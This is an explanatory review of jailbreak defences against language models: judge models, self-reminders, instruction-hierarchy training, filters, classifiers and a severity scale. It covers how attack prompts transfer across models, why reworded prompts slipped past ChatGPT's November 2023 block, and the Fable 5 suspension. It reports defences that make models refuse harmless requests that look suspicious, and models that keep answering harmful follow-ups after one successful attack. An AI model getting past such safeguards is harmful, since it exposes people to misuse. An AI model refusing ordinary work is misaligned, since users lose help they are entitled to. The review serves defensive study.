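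A judge can also check the reply. Zhang et al., in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, ask the model to repeat its own output and treat failure to do so as a sign of harm. This keeps the model in the role in which it learned to refuse. With Llama-2-7B, when set to catch 90% of harmful outputs, the method wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, compared with 24.8% for an earlier approach.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge with a test for hidden content. One prompted model breaks the request down into a structured outline. Another rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If an attack scatters its purpose across pieces of code, for example, the outline will probably omit some of it, and the rebuilt request will look weaker or vaguer than the original. A separate judge checks the original for harmful intent. The system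 blocks the request if it fails either check.

### The defences side by side

Yin and colleagues also ran most of these defences on one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows results for 390 prompts in the style of DAN and 82 prompts from PAIR, the program that keeps rewording a request. It also covers harmless requests, of which 805 are ordinary and 775 look suspicious.

| Defence | DAN attacks that worked | PAIR attacks that worked | Ordinary requests refused | Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused |
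|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Examples of refusals (ICD) | 42.1% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder, hand-written | 40.0% | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder, optimised | 38.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| SelfDefend, judging intent | 37.4% | 15.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Goal prioritisation | 32.6% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| DoubtProbe | 24.9% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

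The DAN tactic was more than three years old by then, yet these prompts were harder to stop than PAIR's under every defence except ICD. The hand-written reminder that had cut the attack success rate on ChatGPT by 48 points cut DAN's by less than three on Qwen. *All in How You Ask for It* had found the reminder more effective against hand-written attacks than against automated ones, but the reverse was true on Qwen. So a defensive prompt that works on one model may do very little on another.

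SelfDefend did not cover all existing jailbreaks, and the examples of refusals had almost no effect. Optimising the reminder stopped slightly more attacks and made the model refuse fewer ordinary requests. Goal prioritisation was the most effective of the defences that only add text to the model's own input, but it also led to the most refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

DoubtProbe cut the success rate of DAN attacks to 24.9%, which is a little puzzling. With only the judge, the rate was 32.6%, and with only the rebuilding test it was 42.3%, barely lower than with no defence. Since the full system blocks whatever either part blocks, its rate should have been about 32%. The rest of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps variation between runs. When Yin and colleagues let three attack programs adapt to DoubtProbe's responses, the programs succeeded 4%,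 10% and 22% of the time.

The extra models add little delay because they run while the main model is writing its reply. DoubtProbe increased response time by 5% and the self-reminders by about 22%, though these timings come from only a handful of prompts.

### Why defensive text has no guaranteed priority

The main objection to these defences is that a defensive prompt is only more text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it over the attacker's. A judge model is a partial exception because ordinary software can enforce its verdict, but its input still includes the attacker's words, which could influence that verdict.

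*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) measured how often models follow the developer's instruction when the user's message contradicts it. Each of eight models followed an instruction in the system prompt at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user's message demanded the opposite, the rate ranged from 10% to 96% across models. Three of the models, two of them versions of Llama, followed the developer's instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than a comparison with both instructions in the user's message would predict.

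A system prompt differs from a user's message in its position, role markers and often how it describes itself. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effects of these differences by giving 14 open models identical instructions in different ways. The instructions conflicted on mundane points, such as how to capitalise a field name. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the earlier line's advantage shrank or reversed.

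When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later lines, the Qwen models followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had been trained to rank instructions by source, followed the policy in most cases. But when the task was to choose a tool or a file to write to, every model, including gpt-oss, followed the policy less often in the privileged system or developer message than when the same words came first in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points. The models also hardly ever pointed out that their instructions conflicted, so a developer would get little warning that a model had not followed a rule.

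### Training models to rank instructions

The reply to this objection is to train the model to follow the priority order. Wallace and colleagues described an early version of Harmony's ranking, without the separate developer level, and called it an instruction hierarchy. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with those above it. For example, a chatbot with a system prompt about selling cars should agree if a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the user asks it to sell a car for a dollar.

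For compatible instructions, they created training examples by splitting a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not proceed otherwise.

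Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the hierarchy made it more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. Wallace and colleagues found that this worked far better than describing the hierarchy in the system prompt. However, on two tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system prompt.

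Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training examples contained none. Wallace and colleagues placed the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the model can't have resisted them by ranking them below the developer's text. Something broader must have changed, perhaps a general wariness of text that looks like an attack. A hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions, so it gives a model a reason to refuse a user's harmful request only if the system prompt contains a rule against it.

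*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, took the method further with GPT-5-Mini. During training, an attacking model kept rewriting its messages to make GPT-5-Mini break higher-ranking instructions. The tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, were simple enough for a short program to mark, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn a good mark by fooling a human or AI judge. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, and leaving these out of training lowered the helpfulness score on safety tests from 0.77 to 0.61.

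Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. None of the hierarchy tasks involved judging harmful content, so this is a good sign for rules in system prompts. The model's science and maths scores held steady, but its score for matching users' preferences fell, and its replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

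Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to break the models' rules, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. A prompted judge that checked each reply lowered this to 7.1%. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, so the success rates understate the improvement. However, the tasks were of the same types as in training, which probably made the trained model look more resistant than it would be on other types.

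Outside tests show that models still follow the ranking unevenly. Laddha and colleagues cite several benchmarks, including IHEval (2025), that found models often break the hierarchy. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models put the system prompt above the user 84.6% of the time on average, but resisted instructions in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, but those instructions came from templates, and nobody revised them in response to the model's behaviour.

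### Which side's prompts are more brittle

Defensive prompts are brittle in much the same ways as attacks. Their effect depends on both the model and the request. The reminder's results differed across ChatGPT, Vicuna and Qwen, and with the reminder in place, ChatGPT still wrote misinformation more often than it helped with overtly criminal requests such as blackmail. Small changes in wording can also undo the benefit, as adding examples did for Qwen-7B-Chat.

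A developer writes the defensive prompt before the attack arrives, and the attacker can then test attacks against it, which is why Nasr, Carlini and colleagues called their 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attackers may even be able to read the defence, since prompt leaking can extract a system prompt. Xie and colleagues found that the jailbreaks most resistant to their reminder included some that banned phrases a successful defence would produce, such as warnings or mentions of being a responsible AI. They also wrote two attacks telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's text. The reminder mostly still worked, but two attacks written by the defence's own inventors are weak evidence of its strength. A judge has the advantage of reading the attack before it decides, even if its own instructions are fixed in advance.

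Attackers can also change their text faster. They can send a new version with every message, and a failed attempt has little consequence for them unless the developer is watching the account. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, only 1.5% of individual attempts on the original GPT-5-Mini worked, but about 33 attempts per task were enough to break more than a third of the tasks. A developer can edit a system prompt just as quickly, and the edit protects every user at once. But it also affects every harmless conversation, so a careful developer will test it first.

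Defenders, like attackers, have to rework their prompts when the model changes. Repeating the developer's instruction after the user's text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. After the hierarchy training, Guo and colleagues found that this kind of addition improved robustness little and reduced ability more than before, and some of the safeguards they tried made the model less robust.

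## How far one fixed attack prompt reaches

A hand-written attack starts out working for one request on one model. Someone can then try the prompt with a different request, on another model, or on a later version of the same model, or can continue the conversation and ask for more. The prompt's reach is how well it keeps working under each of these four changes, and a rigid prompt has little reach.

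Success rates can hide rigidity. Take the cooking assistant that its developer has restricted to food, and suppose it comes in three versions, each built on a different model. Somebody working with Model A writes a template that passes football questions off as cooking questions. A tester then sends four off-topic requests to each model, ten times each, and gets these (invented) success rates:

| Off-topic request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
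|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the offside rule | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Compare two goalkeepers | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Predict a cup final | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommend a film | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 5% | 0% |

A tester who had only Model A would report an attack success rate of 75%, but three of the four requests are about football. The template nearly always fails on requests about films, and it hardly works on the other two models.

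The whole-table average of 27% is misleading in a different way. A template that worked 27% of the time in every cell would have the same average, but anyone could get it to work for any request on any model by retrying. At least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 96% of the time. The football template, by contrast, failed in all ten tries on Model C.

Testing how rigid a fixed attack prompt is therefore requires separate results for each request and each model. Public rankings of models usually serve another purpose. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Its combined score helps a buyer choose between models, but it can't show which requests and models any one technique works on.

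### Other requests

Some fixed templates have worked on a great many requests, so the case for rigidity is weakest here. Wei and colleagues' largest combination of tactics worked on 93% of a fresh set of requests to GPT-4. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted their attacks to each model but not to each request. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they wrote a template with a slot for the request and tuned its rules one at a time on that model. It succeeded on all 50 of their harmful requests, where success meant that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10.

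The football template fails on requests about films because its disguise is about football, but a template doesn't have to mention any subject. If it works by making the model's other training conflict with its refusal training, the request inserted into it probably matters much less.

But GPT-3.5 Turbo had no strong classifiers around it, and broad jailbreaks seem much harder to achieve on a system that has them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. The company's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests in this margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but not to clearly harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits only some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. When Anthropic published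 these definitions on 30 June 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the company classed every jailbreak reported by then as minor.

A jailbreak that is "universal" in this sense works on a wide range of requests, but it may work on only one model. The definition doesn't say how wide that range must be, although FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for safety, does set a threshold. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal ones, which elicit some information in specific circumstances.

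The distinction matters because serious harm often takes many steps. An attack on a company's network might require the attacker to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move from one machine to the next and get the stolen data out. Suppose each of n steps needs a forbidden answer, and the template works on each step independently, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The chance of getting every answer is then

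p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an attack has ten steps and the template has a 50% chance of working at each, the chance of getting through all ten is about 0.1%. If the attacker can try each step five times, the chance rises to 97% at each step and 73% for all ten. Repetition can therefore make up for a template being unreliable but not for it being narrow, because if the template has no chance of working at one of the steps, the attack will fail however often the attacker tries.

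The attacker may still be able to complete the missing step another way, such as with their own knowledge, an ordinary hacking tool or a second narrow jailbreak. A broad jailbreak is therefore probably most useful to attackers with little knowledge of their own. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what the attacker can do.

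### Other models

The template succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none with Llama-2-Chat, in any of its three sizes. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Llama models with a safety prompt from Meta, which may account for part of the difference. They reached 100% on Llama only after a program searched for extra text to append to each request.

Other models had different weaknesses. R2D2, a model trained to resist one kind of automated attack, was especially vulnerable to a template that included an example of bad behaviour to imitate. GPT-4o needed its own version of the original template. The paper concludes that no single method works on every model. In 2023, *MasterKey* had similarly found that prompts that worked on ChatGPT failed on Google's Bard. Wu and colleagues' tests of DeepInception in 2026 also gave very different results across models.

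In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why a prompt transfers in some cases and not in others. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies, and counted the prompt as a success on another model if the highest-scoring of that model's ten replies reached at least 0.5.

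They measured the similarity of two models using harmless text only, so that refusals would not affect the result. Each model read the same 10,000 prompts. For every prompt, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest activations, which they called its neighbours. Two models are similar if they tend to give the same prompts the same neighbours:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

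In the most similar pairs of models, a prompt's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Results for less similar pairs varied, and some also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from the same family, so shared training might explain both their similarity and their shared weaknesses. Angell and colleagues therefore made models from different families more alike. In three experiments, they trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless instructions, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. The two models became more similar, and prompts that worked on the imitator became more effective on the model it had imitated. The imitator never saw the other model's replies to harmful requests,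 so this is better evidence that similarity itself matters.

The paper concludes from its results that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in refusal training. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The main measure shows how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts which prompts will succeed on another, so it could be high even if only a few of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on the second model. Also, not all 33 strategies were hand-written templates. The study still suggests that a template is more likely to work on a model closely related to the one it was written for than on an unrelated one.

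The description of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, reports transfer over a much larger gap, with jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It gives no success rates, and the guest also discusses training AI attackers, so people may not have written these jailbreaks by hand. Even so, the developer of a large commercial model can't assume it is safe from a prompt developed on a small one.

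Recent models still differ a good deal in how they respond to attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws its attacks from public red-team competitions, tests 54 models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. In results reported in November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages over many attacks, so they don't show whether the attacks that worked on Astra also worked on Gemini.

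For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. An attacker whose prompt fails on Fable 5 could therefore switch to a less secure model instead of improving the prompt, provided that model is capable enough to help.

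### Later versions and longer conversations

A developer can change a chatbot without changing its name, either by retraining the model or by changing only the filters around it. Either change can stop a prompt that worked the day before. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's brief suspension. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 still worked after months in circulation.

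A successful attack prompt may affect more than the first answer in a conversation. The attack text and the model's forbidden answer both stay in the token sequence, where they can influence what the model writes next.

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep answering harmful questions after a single attack. They used four automated attacks to ask 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now old, 320 harmful questions, then asked more questions without any attack. When they followed each opening question with ten unrelated harmful ones, the models answered between 20% and 29% of these on average, depending on the attack. When they followed it with 11 questions on the same subject, the averages were between 53% and 65%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because they asked the related questions only after a successful attack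 but asked the unrelated ones after failed attacks too.

The figures for unrelated questions are also hard to interpret because some models may have answered them without any attack. Zephyr, an open model, answered about two-thirds of them or more, while the smallest Llama 2 model answered less than 4%. A more cautious measure in the paper counts only the questions that a model answered as follow-ups but had not answered when the same questions opened the conversation under attack. That gain averaged 9% to 12%. It may still be slightly too high, because most questions were asked several times as follow-ups, which gave the model more chances to answer them.

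Related follow-ups worked less often on the better-defended models. Claude 3 Sonnet answered between 10% and 18% of them, depending on the attack, and the smallest Llama 2 model answered between 14% and 25%. One successful attack therefore got the attacker some further answers from these models, but most follow-ups failed. Programs wrote the opening prompts in this experiment, but a hand-written prompt stays in the sequence in the same way.

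### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The CJS levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

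A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single software vulnerability scores 0.
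- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the initial level, but if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Raters may raise the initial level but not lower it.

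Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack taken directly from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic's examples also include Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In two examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can, so the jailbreak has a high capability gain. In another, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but it is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain and the level are both 0. Anthropic made a similar argument about the technique that Amazon reported, after finding that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

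A rigid prompt can still get a fairly high total, even slightly higher than a universal jailbreak's. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A template that is posted online, works on the first try against one vulnerability, and gives an attacker moderate help might score 2 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, for a total of 10 out of 16. A universal jailbreak that helps experts a great deal, but is secret and takes skill to use, might score 4, 4, 1 and 0 on the same axes, for a total of 9.

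This makes some sense, because anyone can use the posted template today and hardly anyone has the universal jailbreak. But if the universal jailbreak leaked, its total would immediately rise from 9 to 13. A developer who used the totals to decide what to fix first might put off the more dangerous problem until after the leak.

Breadth also covers only one of the four directions of reach. The sum does not account for whether a prompt works on other companies' models or whether it will survive the next update, although raters may raise the level if a developer cannot fix the problem soon.

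A narrow prompt with a severe result is a harder test for the scale. Suppose a private, unreliable technique gets a model to find one new, critical flaw in software that runs on millions of computers, like Log4Shell in 2021. On the same assumed ranges, it might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. That is 5 out of 16, half the total of the posted template, even though a single answer could do enormous damage. Anthropic lists a severe individual output as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. A rater using the draft can therefore give such a prompt a suitable rating, but must rely on judgement rather than the sum to do so.

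So it matters who does the judging. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It adds that the criteria leave out what a model can do, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can act on live infrastructure than on a customer service chatbot. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that developers listen to outside testers but already dispute the severity of the testers' findings and decide alone when to update safeguards.

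The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared system should make it harder for one company to play down a jailbreak of its own model, but the Forum's members are also AI developers, so the objection about ownership still applies.

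## How known attack prompts are blocked, and how well blocking holds

A developer with a copy of a working attack prompt can block that exact text within minutes, or spend weeks training a system to recognise the idea behind it. Broader blocks are harder to evade by rewording, but they usually stop more harmless requests too.

### From matching text to closing accounts

The narrowest block is a list of forbidden strings. Ordinary software rejects any message that contains one. If the string is a long passage from a jailbreak, hardly any harmless messages will contain it, but an attacker can get past the block by changing one word. A shorter string, such as the name DAN, would catch more versions of the attack but would also block many harmless messages about people called Dan.

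A similarity filter blocks messages that are close to a known attack without being identical. It might measure closeness by edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Suppose a 3,000-character attack prompt consists of a template and a 100-character request. Replacing the request with another of the same length produces a prompt that is still about 97% or more similar to the original. A filter that blocks any prompt more than 80% similar to a known attack would catch the template with any short request in it, as well as light rewordings. It would not catch a new template built on the same tactic.

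A filter can also compare meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. In principle, this could block a tactic even when the wording changes. But when Shen and colleagues mapped prompts this way for *Do Anything Now*, most of the jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter broad enough to catch new role-play jailbreaks would probably block many of these harmless prompts too.

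A developer can retrain the model itself by adding examples of the attack, paired with refusals, to its refusal training. If the examples are few and nearly identical, the model may learn to refuse only that template. A varied set may teach it to refuse other prompts that use the same tactic, as Anthropic's training of Claude v1.3 apparently did for role-play. Retraining is slower than updating a filter because the developer has to check that the new model still does everything else properly.

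Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from attacks generated by a language model. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. A language model then writes many requests and replies of both kinds, and rewrites them in other languages and in the styles of known jailbreaks. The developer trains classifiers on the results to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Because the training examples disguise the same forbidden subject in many ways, the classifiers can block general tactics as well as specific prompt templates. The output classifier can also catch a forbidden answer whatever prompt produced it, provided the answer is recognisable.

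With rapid response, the developer accepts that some attacks will get through and tries to shorten how long they work. It collects a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variants, and retrains a classifier on them. This should stop the template, and it may stop the tactic if the variants differ enough from the originals. Rapid response only works if somebody notices the attack. To help find attacks, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

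Acting against accounts is the broadest measure because it doesn't depend on recognising any particular prompt. A developer can suspend a user who sends hundreds of variations on a refused request, even if each one looks innocent. Suspension blocks only the user, who may return with a new account or post the prompt for others to use. Records of the attempts are still useful as examples for rapid response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, gives this use as a reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

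### What a small error rate costs

Nearly all messages to a chatbot are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate adds up. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them is a jailbreak attempt. That makes 1,000 attempts. A classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless messages. (All these numbers are invented.) Each day it blocks:

0.99 × 1,000 = 990 attacks

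0.005 × 9,999,000 ≈ 50,000 harmless messages

Only about 2% of the blocked messages are attacks. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of 50, to about 0.01%.

Blocking works much better when a second classifier checks what the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2026 successor to the original system. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can flag too much because a flag no longer means a refusal.

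To continue the example, suppose the cheap classifier flags 99% of attacks and 5% of harmless messages. The expensive one then blocks 98% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless messages it receives. Together they block about 970 attacks and 5,000 harmless messages a day. The developer lets through 20 more attacks but blocks 45,000 fewer harmless messages, and the expensive classifier processes only 5% of the traffic. Anthropic lowered the running cost further with probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity as input.

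The error rate also depends on the subject, because in some fields harmless and harmful requests look much the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* points out that scientists looking for a treatment sometimes have to produce the compounds that cause the disease. In cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. It can also adjust its safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but interferes with more programmers' work.

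### ChatGPT's block of November 2023

Prompts shared during ChatGPT's first year show in detail what happened when a developer blocked known attacks. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

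Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by edit distance. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families circulated for 42 days on average. Larger families lasted about 208 days, perhaps because people kept copying and adapting prompts that worked.

The researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which gave 107,250 samples. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table shows how often three successive versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

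| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average of 55 common jailbreaks | Best common jailbreak | Average of 129 rarer jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

Five of the common prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both the March version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. That doesn't prove it worked the whole time, but the June update had made little difference to the common prompts as a group. In November, the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%) fell below 10%, including some that had been among the most effective.

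GPT-3.5 answered many of the questions without any jailbreak, especially those on political lobbying, both before and after the November update. OpenAI had apparently blocked the attack prompts rather than the topics. After the update, users were much less likely to get an answer if they put a question inside a well-known jailbreak than if they simply asked it.

When the researchers put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, GPT-3.5 still refused. So the block applied to the whole template, whatever question it contained, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. These refusals are strictly false positives, but they must have affected few people, since hardly anyone puts harmless questions in a jailbreak prompt.

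The block worked much less well against reworded prompts. When random typos changed 1%, 5% and 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7%, and the average prompt's went from 10.3% to 26.9%, 38.8% and 27.9%. Rewording restored most of the best prompt's effectiveness, but the average reworded prompt still did no better than a plain question. Paraphrasing the prompts with a program gave similar averages, between 34% and 38%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a prompt's original score.

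A prompt with typing errors in a tenth of its words is still almost identical to the original by edit distance. Even a crude similarity filter should have caught it, so OpenAI's safeguard was probably something else, perhaps retraining or a classifier that relied too much on particular phrases.

Some of the rarer prompts also survived. Three of the 129 still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Two of those came from Discord, where some users asked others not to share prompts on public platforms in case OpenAI detected them, and a developer can't easily block a prompt it has never seen.

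The separate filters available in 2023 added little. On the March version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's moderation tool, which checked the replies, cut the average success rate of the common jailbreaks from 68.5% to 59.4%, though it cut the most effective prompt's rate by 43 points. Two other companies' filters lowered the average by at most three points. *Do Anything Now* suggests that the filters' training data was too limited, a weakness that generated variants are meant to fix.

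### Repairs that catch harmless neighbours

A developer that also wants to stop rewordings of an attack has to decide how far the block should extend. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairs can block harmful prompts that resemble an attack without also blocking similar but harmless ones.

For each of eight open models, the researchers chose 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For every prompt, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful purpose, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words. A good repair should make the target model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts.

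The repairs were four forms of activation steering, which pushes a model's activations towards refusal while it runs. The table gives the results for two of the four main models tested.

| Repair | Qwen 3B: harmful refused | Qwen 3B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
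| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, and it made Gemma refuse most harmless ones. AlphaSteer did far better on Qwen, where it stopped nearly as many harmful prompts as AST and only slightly reduced the share of harmless prompts answered. This selectivity may not carry over to other models. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer cut the share of harmless prompts answered from 97.1% to 73.8%.

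A developer could easily miss this damage. When Canesse and colleagues applied CAST to Llama 8B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by only 0.07 points, but the rate at which it answered harmless prompts that resemble blocked ones dropped by 26 points.

Without any repair, the four models refused only 18% to 40% of the original prompts and their variants, so most rewordings of a working prompt also got past refusal. But a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. The figures also may not apply to long jailbreak templates, because the prompts included plain harmful questions.

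These experiments repaired small open models by changing their internals. A classifier that guards a commercial system works differently, but its developer must also choose which prompts similar to a known attack to block.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had to make that choice in June 2026, under pressure from the US government. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

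According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said the officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's later description of their report, they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement.

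Anthropic argued that the technique was little more than asking the model to fix the bugs in a particular codebase. It considered this routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only because of their safety margin. Every other model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. The company said a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

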